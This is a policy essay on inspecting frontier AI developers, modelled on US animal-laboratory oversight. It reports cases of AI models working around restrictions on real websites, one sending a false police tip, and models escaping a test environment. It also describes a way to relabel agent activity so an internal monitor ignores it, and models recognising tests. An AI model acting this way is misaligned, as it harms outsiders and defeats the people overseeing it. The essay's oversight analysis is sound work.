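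A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The definition is narrow, and a model that breaks into a website but harms nobody may well fall outside it.

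The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Employees in other roles have to rely on more general laws.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not assign any official to visit developers and check whether employees follow the company's published framework. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

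### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated when she signed it in December 2025. Developers have no duties under the act until it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California's SB 53 usually allows 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the law has no whistleblower section of its own.

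New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish a yearly report. The department already sends examiners into banks, so it has more experience of inspection than most regulators the legislature could have chosen. But the Act does not provide for routine on-site examinations of AI developers, and the office will mostly work from what the companies file.

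### Voluntary testing in the US and the UK

Government specialists examine some models before release, by agreement with the developers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute.

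Under these agreements, neither institute can compel a developer to take part. The company decides what to share and when, and it can still release a model that the testers object to. When the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they noted that their time and resources were limited.

The access can still be better than an ordinary customer's. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes and versions of models without some of their safeguards. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws would have let an outsider take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

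This is the best argument for voluntary testing. A company that invites experts in has good reason to show them the difficult parts and to act on what they find. However, the institutes were looking for flaws in a product that OpenAI wanted to secure, not checking whether OpenAI had kept its promises. A company with something to hide could offer less access.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

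Without inspectors, governments usually learn about an accident inside an AI developer when the developer tells them. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

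In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

The harm seems to have been slight, but a false lead in a murder inquiry could have wasted days of detectives' time or led them to suspect an innocent person. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking through its records and publishing the results, including embarrassing ones. Outsiders would have had great difficulty finding the case, since the police who had the tip had no reason to connect it with a test at an AI company. Anthropic had the records of the test but had not noticed what was in them.

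Faster reporting deadlines would not have helped much. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline will also depend on what the company knows. A developer that takes two months to notice an incident can report it the next day and be on time, so a company could benefit from not looking hard for incidents. The Philadelphia tip probably would not have counted under SB 53 anyway, because it injured nobody and came from a fairly small model.

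A developer can also know about an incident and not report it, even when it has a duty to do so. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May 2026, in which its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

### Proposals for evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed stationing outsiders at AI developers, where the records are kept. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could act. The September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea.

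*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

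Evaluators inside a company could look at what it does between releases, which the voluntary tests mostly miss. How useful they were would depend on what they could access. For example, an evaluator working at Anthropic in July without access to test records would not have learned about the Philadelphia tip before the police did.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only type questions and read answers will miss important faults. They recommend access to the model's internal workings, and also to documents, training data and the company's own test results. Access to these documents, data and results matters most for cases like Philadelphia, where the evidence is in the records of a test.

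*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues that auditors should examine the company as well as its models. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Current practice is much closer to the lowest level, and the highest would need verification techniques that nobody has yet shown to work across a whole company.

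David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic can afford a team to deal with resident evaluators, but a young competitor might not be able to. A company that already spends heavily on safety would also benefit from a law that made its rivals spend more.

The suspicion is reasonable, but it is a stronger objection to some versions of the plan than to others. Legislators could limit evaluators to the largest developers, as California did with its $500 million threshold, and pay for them from public funds. A small company would then bear little of the cost until it grew. The power to block training is harder to defend, because an official who can stop one company's project can put a competitor ahead.

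Evaluators who work inside a company could also be captured by it. If they spend years among its staff, depend on them for explanations and perhaps hope to work there later, they may become reluctant to report them. The EU's 12-month check on experts' contracts covers past ties to a provider but not later job offers.

Security is a more practical worry. Anyone who can copy a model's weights can steal the product, and a dangerous model is worse with a thief than with a careless developer. Evaluators could work on the company's own machines, with no way to copy the weights off them, but they would then depend on the company to supply their tools and to show them everything they need to see.

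## How the features of animal-laboratory inspection would work at an AI developer

Few people have compared the oversight of animal laboratories with that of AI developers, and most of those who have were asking how to protect AI systems rather than how to protect people from them.

### Published comparisons

The closest comparison is *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), by the public administration scholar Sara Jordan, though it is about committees rather than government inspectors. It draws on the American committees that review research on human subjects, animals and genetically engineered organisms. Jordan thought the last of these, called biosafety committees, were the best model for AI because they deal with the most uncertain science. Jordan borrowed the role of veterinarian from animal care committees. An AI committee would need "robot veterinarians",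 experts who work with AI systems throughout the systems' lives and have real power over decisions. The committee would have at least seven members, one of them from outside the institution, and would register with the government.

Other writers compare the AI system to the laboratory animal. In an essay republished by Big Think, the philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel proposed committees "much like animal care committees" to check whether AI research might harm a conscious machine. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) also treats animal care committees as a partial model, but notes that researchers consider them too onerous and ethicists too permissive. The philosopher Gary Comstock doubts that current AI can feel anything. In *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Comstock suggested that future systems may be so capable that we would want them to seek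 approval before experimenting on us.

People who study AI safety regulation have mostly looked at industries other than animal research. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) draws on the rules for pathogens, chemicals, pesticides, experimental aircraft and drugs, among others. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scores federal agencies on measures such as staff expertise and fines against large companies, and APHIS is not among the 16 agencies it lists as top scorers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators the access an employee has, and cites nuclear power, banking and meat production as precedents.

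APHIS appears in this literature for another of its jobs, helping to run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines that program for lessons about AI. Like the Act, the program applies to private laboratories regardless of who funds their work, but it requires a laboratory to get approval before it starts.

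Nobody seems to have examined how each of the Act's features would work at an AI developer, so the analysis below is original except where it cites a source.

### Which developers, and which of their models

The Act covers drug companies even when they pay for their own research, and an AI law would need the same rule. *ESR* (2021) describes a university panel that reviews the social risks of AI projects before researchers can receive money from a major grant programme. Of the researchers surveyed and interviewed, 58 percent felt the panel had influenced their project's design. But a developer funded by investment and sales could ignore such a panel because it wouldn't need the grant.

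A substitute for "covered animal" is harder to find. Computing power is the most convenient, since a developer can estimate it before training starts and California's SB 53 already uses it. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, an eighth of the threshold, and the law would no longer cover it.

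A threshold based on yearly spending would cover a company that runs many medium-sized experiments, none of them over the computing limit. A threshold based on capability would be closest to what people worry about, but somebody has to test a model to learn what it can do, and the developer is usually the first to do so. A list of dangerous capabilities would also have gaps. Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out that the select agent rules, which cover listed pathogens, miss new ones that scientists might engineer.

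A reasonable law would use computing power or spending to decide which companies it covers, and model capability to decide how closely to inspect them. It should cover all of a company's models. APHIS inspectors ignore most of the mice and rats in a registered laboratory, and an AI law limited to the largest models would similarly miss smaller ones, such as the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

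Another advantage of the Act is that it applies as soon as a laboratory intends to use animals, long before there is a drug to sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) shows that AI rules are much less clear about systems that a company uses only internally. An AI law modelled on the Act would apply from the first large training run.

### Registration without permission

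Registering with APHIS is free and takes about two weeks. An AI developer could register almost as easily by naming a responsible official and listing the places where it trains and runs models, including rented data centres.

An AI developer that moves from small models to one of the largest ever trained should have to tell the regulator in advance, even though APHIS doesn't require notice when a laboratory changes species. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such notice before each of the most advanced training runs. Regulators might later also require a risk assessment, and eventually approve or reject each run.

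Unlike the Act, the select agent programme lets officials take away a laboratory's registration. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, it suspended or revoked the registrations of 10 laboratories between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 were registered. Registration can also be slow. An official at one laboratory told them that a researcher there faced a year's wait to register.

A year's wait would be close to a ban for a company whose models go out of date in months. A better rule would let developers begin once they have filed the form, as laboratories can, and let the regulator suspend the registration after a serious violation. The power to suspend would give the regulator some of the leverage that APHIS had over Santa Cruz Biotechnology through the company's dealer licence.

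### A committee inside the company

Suppose a developer wants to test whether a new model can break into computer networks. Under a rule like the Act's, the team would first write a protocol stating the purpose of the test, the tools and passwords the model gets, the websites it can reach, who watches it, and when the test must stop. An internal committee would then have to approve the protocol. A committee member might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face by asking how the team knew that the model could not reach the open internet.

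Prior approval would therefore work well for risky tests, but not for everything. An animal laboratory might write ten new protocols a year, while engineers and their AI agents could start hundreds of small experiments in a day, more than any committee could read. Jordan proposes sorting projects by risk, as biosafety committees do. The developer would only have to notify the committee of the least risky projects. Others would need the committee's approval, and some, such as deploying a system without a reliable off switch, would also need review by a federal committee.

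An AI developer's committee would need stricter membership rules than the Act's. Neuralink could fill most of its committee with employees who held shares, and an AI developer's staff may have even more money at stake in the next release. NIH's ban on voting by people with a financial interest in the sponsor would stop most of them from voting. Jordan's single outsider on a committee of seven looks too weak, since the other six could ignore that person. Biosafety committees must have at least two outside members.

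The outsiders would also need clear permission to warn others of danger, which the Act does not give its committee members. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators take serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to the government if those fail to act. The same route would suit committee members.

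### What an inspector could see

An inspector at an AI developer would have to work almost entirely from records, tests and conversations. A veterinarian can often tell that a rabbit is ill by looking at it, but a hall of servers looks the same whether a training run is going well or badly.

| What the inspector wants to know | At an animal laboratory | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What is on the premises? | Count the animals | Compare the list of models with computing records |
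| Is anything wrong today? | Look at the animals | Read alerts and a sample of what AI agents have done, and test the models |
| Did staff follow the approved plan? | Compare the protocol with surgical logs | Compare the plan with the model's actual permissions and logs |
| What did nobody write down? | Ask the animal care staff | Interview engineers and sit in on meetings |

Two trials in 2026 give some idea of how long this takes. In March, one person from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the system monitored only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Someone could change one setting to relabel an agent's activity, and the system would then ignore it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone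 without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to stay two days but needed six. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

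An APHIS inspector may spend a few hours a year at a laboratory. One person spent three weeks at Anthropic examining part of one safety system. An AI inspector who came for an afternoon could check that the company had a monitoring policy but would have little chance of learning whether the monitoring worked.

Interviews would matter more than they do under the Act, where the inspection guide treats them as a supplement. Engineers know which alerts they have learned to ignore but may never have written this down. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. The law would have to protect employees who talk to inspectors.

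### Unannounced visits and the timing of a training run

Surprise visits would help at an AI developer, as they do at a laboratory, but a yearly visit would usually miss the events that matter.

The following figures are illustrative. A company trains one large model in a year, over 90 days, and an inspector comes once, on a random day. The chance that the visit falls within the training run is

90 / 365 ≈ 25 percent.

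With four visits on independent random days, the chance that at least one falls within the run is

1 − (275 / 365)⁴ ≈ 68 percent.

The inspector would need 11 random visits to have more than a 95 percent chance of catching the run. Four evenly spaced visits, about 91 days apart, would catch it almost every time, but the company would soon learn the dates. A risky test that lasts two days is much harder to catch, because a single random visit has about a 0.5 percent chance of falling within it.

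These odds matter less at an AI developer than at a laboratory, because computers can keep a full record. If a pig limps in March and dies in April, an inspector who comes in June has only the notes that staff chose to write. An AI developer can save every action its agents take, along with copies of the model from different stages of training (checkpoints). A rule requiring developers to keep these records would probably achieve more than several extra visits, and it would be cheaper.

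The checkpoints are important because an inspector who tested only the finished model could miss problems that were easier to see earlier in training. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which signs of scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues a goal of its own, grew during training and then became harder to see.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model's output mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. An inspector may therefore need to see how the model behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, in addition to visiting the company unannounced. Records of ordinary work are useful for this because the model did that work outside the inspector's tests.

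Anderson-Samways and Acharya think surprise inspections may be less relevant to AI, because a company could train a model to pass a test whenever the test takes place. Charnock and colleagues note that truly unannounced visits could be expensive if staff had to drop their work or pause a large training run.

The regulator could reduce these costs by vetting inspectors and preparing their computers and accounts in advance. It could also announce the date of an inspection but not which agents, experiments or weeks of logs the inspectors would ask for. This would keep most of the benefit of surprise, provided the company could not alter old records.

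Inspectors might not be allowed to enter an AI developer's premises without a warrant, because AI developers have no long history of detailed federal regulation. A US inspection law should therefore probably let inspectors seek a warrant when a company refuses entry. The inspection could still be a surprise, because a judge can issue a warrant without warning the company.

Permanent inspectors would avoid the timing problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence at AI developers. They also recommend that evaluators from outside the company review the findings, in case the resident evaluators grow too close to it.

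### Undeclared computing sites

An AI developer could hide a training run more easily than Santa Cruz Biotechnology could hide its goats. The developer could rent computers in another company's data centre, perhaps abroad, and its own offices would look no different.

Inspectors could look for gaps in the accounts. In an invented example, a developer declares 100,000 specialized chips. Running all year, they provide

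100,000 × 24 × 365 = 876 million chip-hours.

If the training runs, experiments and customer services that the company reports account for 700 million, the inspector can ask what happened to the other 176 million. Some chips will have been idle or broken, and the records should show which.

This check works only for chips the developer has declared. To find others, inspectors would need invoices from cloud providers, chip sellers' records or a tip from an employee. A law requiring large cloud providers to report their biggest customers would give inspectors a second list to compare with the developer's own. APHIS had no such list when it inspected Santa Cruz.

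Inspectors could also visit the data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections, including surprise ones, as feasible for regulators now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector in the building can count machines and check serial numbers, but still needs the logs to learn what the machines are computing.

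### Lighter inspection for accredited firms

Since 2019, APHIS has inspected some laboratories less thoroughly because they have AAALAC accreditation. An AI regulator will probably face pressure to do the same, because private auditing of developers is already growing. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

Private auditors could still do some of the work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals for private firms to audit a developer's management and security under public supervision, while government staff carry out the most safety-critical tests of models. Unlike under the APHIS policy, the government would do the most important part of the inspection itself every year.

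Accredited animal laboratories tend to be the largest, and the figures don't show that they are safer. The best-accredited AI developers would probably also be the largest and have the most powerful models. If inspectors checked accredited developers less closely, they would give the least scrutiny to those whose accidents could do the most damage.

Conflicts of interest would be worse too. AAALAC has so many fee-paying members that it can afford to lose one. An auditor with five AI developers as equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if it failed one of them. The regulator could choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund, so that no developer could punish a bad report by hiring somebody else.

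Inspectors could still save time by using auditors' findings to decide where to look first. The regulator should not cut its own inspections until several years of results show that accredited developers are safer.

### Publishing reports

Anyone can read APHIS's inspection reports, and an AI regulator should publish its reports too. Customers, journalists and insurers could use them even if the regulator never imposed a fine. But unlike a report on a broken cage, a report on a hole in an AI developer's security could help a thief or even another AI system exploit it. The regulator could disclose at once that the hole exists and how serious it is, then publish the technical details after the company has fixed it.

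Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information only on narrow grounds, and the evaluators would keep control of the text and tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions. APHIS adds no such notice to the reports it changes after an appeal.

An AI inspection report should also list what the inspectors did not examine. Like Ridglan Farms, an AI developer would surely advertise a clean record, so readers should be able to tell whether "no violations" refers to the whole company or to one monitoring system over three weeks.

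Jordan also proposed a public register of AI projects, modelled on the registers of clinical trials. Drug companies have adapted to those registers, though they also have secrets to protect. A short entry recording that an AI company had started a large training run would reveal some of its plans to competitors, so the regulator might have to delay publication by a few months.

### Trade secrets and model weights

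Blacking out proprietary information, as APHIS allows, works for a 20-page protocol but not for a model's weights. Inspectors rarely need their own copy of the weights, though. For most purposes they need to run the model, sometimes without its safeguards, and examine its internal workings while it runs, which they can do on the company's machines. They should also check that they are testing the model the company uses, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files.

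Testing on site can be safer than testing remotely because the company doesn't have to send passwords or give access over the internet. Charnock and colleagues list other precautions, such as supervised rooms, company-managed computers, and checks on whatever leaves the building. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can work for a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Under rules that strict, an evaluator could pose less risk than an ordinary engineer, who may be able to join a rival immediately.

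Secrets that inspectors remember are harder to control. An inspector who spends months at one developer will learn which training methods work there, and may then inspect its rival. A separate team for each company would reduce the risk but require more inspectors. The Act's criminal penalties for leaking secrets could carry over, as long as they exempted warnings to the authorities about danger.

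### No power to stop an experiment

An APHIS inspector may not interrupt research. This is the feature least suited to AI.

Somebody must be able to stop a harmful AI agent at once, even if the company does not want to. When an inspector has to leave a sick pig in an experiment, the pig suffers, but people outside the laboratory are in no danger from it. An AI agent that an inspector finds breaking into a hospital's computers is already harming other people, and the harm gets worse every hour.

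There is also less reason to forbid interruptions at an AI developer. Stopping an animal experiment halfway can ruin it, and researchers may have to repeat it with new animals. A developer that has saved a recent checkpoint can usually resume training from it. Leaving thousands of chips idle for three days could be expensive, but it would add about 3 percent to the length of a 90-day run.

The power to suspend an AI developer's work should come in stages. An inspector who saw immediate danger could order the company to cut a model's access to the internet for, say, 48 hours. A senior official would have to approve a longer suspension, and the company could challenge it before a judge. Stopping a whole training run would need even stronger evidence, because a mistaken or politically motivated order could help a competitor.

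The select agent programme shows that a government can refuse some dangerous research without refusing all of it. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that officials examined 20 proposals for restricted experiments between 2014 and 2021 and turned down eight. However, refusing a proposal is easier than stopping work that has already started.

### Who would do the inspecting

APHIS can hire veterinarians, who are trained to recognize a sick animal. There is no comparable training for AI inspectors. The people best able to find faults in a developer's systems often work for AI developers, and governments have struggled to hire them.

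Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that select agent inspectors mostly have adequate expertise but need continuous training to keep up with the science. They suspect biologists are easier for a government to hire than AI experts, partly because salaries at public research institutes are closer to those at a regulator. An AI regulator would probably need its own pay scale. It could also use mixed teams, with a few highly paid specialists to attack the safety systems and investigators on ordinary government salaries to read documents and interview staff.

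Cost need not be a major obstacle. If five developers each had 10 full-time inspectors, each costing $1 million a year in pay, equipment and support, the total would be $50 million, about a third more than the $37.25 million Congress provides to enforce the Act. Developers could pay for this through a fee. Each developer's share would be $10 million a year, a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing.

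### Objections to the comparison

The Act's inspection methods don't depend on whom they protect. Some people will object that the Act protects the wrong party, since an AI law would mainly protect the public. Animal care committees exist for the animals, and Comstock writes that review boards "exist to shield vulnerable subjects from powerful researchers." The Act's standards on pain, cages and exercise would be useless for an AI law, but an inspector can compare a plan with a log whether the plan is meant to protect a rabbit or a hospital. APHIS also uses registration and surprise visits to protect people, crops and livestock in the select agent programme.

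A law that protects people might be easier to enforce, in one respect, than a law that protects animals. Advocacy groups lacked standing to challenge partial inspections, but a company whose servers an AI model had broken into would have an obvious injury and could ask a court to make a negligent regulator act. The company would still need a law that imposed a clear duty on the regulator.

The difference in scale is a more serious problem. When APHIS misses a violation, the harm usually stays within one laboratory. An AI accident could spread to thousands of computers in an afternoon, and some people fear much worse from the most powerful models. Inspectors who read a sample of protocols once a year will miss most isolated faults, which is tolerable if each fault hurts a few animals, but not if one could cause a catastrophe.

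Inspection can still make such an accident less likely by finding the faults that come before it, such as a monitor that misses part of the traffic or passwords that give an agent too much access. METR found such faults at Anthropic before they caused an incident. But inspectors cannot guarantee that a company has no dangerous faults, and the Act's record contains no evidence about preventing rare disasters. An AI law would need other defences, including strong security and limits on what untested models can reach.

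AI also changes much faster than animal care. APHIS took two decades to write standards for birds, and an AI developer might replace its models dozens of times in that period. Even a yearly inspection's findings can be out of date within weeks, because companies keep giving their internal models new tools and permissions.

Legislators can deal with part of this by writing lasting duties into the law and leaving the details to a manual. A duty to record what AI agents do, for instance, should still apply after many generations of models. The regulator could revise its list of tests every few months, but it should have to publish each change and the reason for it, which APHIS did not do in 2019.

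The speed of AI development is another reason for frequent contact, which would be easier for an AI regulator than for APHIS. APHIS has been falling behind as the number of sites grows. An AI regulator might have fewer than ten large developers to watch, compared with about a thousand animal laboratories. Fifty inspectors would be fewer than APHIS has, but enough to keep several in each company all year.

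Having only a few developers to inspect would have drawbacks too. APHIS can compare a thousand laboratories and notice which have unusually many deaths, but an inspector with only five developers to compare would have little idea of what is normal. Each developer would also be far more powerful than a typical laboratory, with lawyers, lobbyists and perhaps government contracts, so a regulator with plenty of inspectors might still hesitate to act on their findings.
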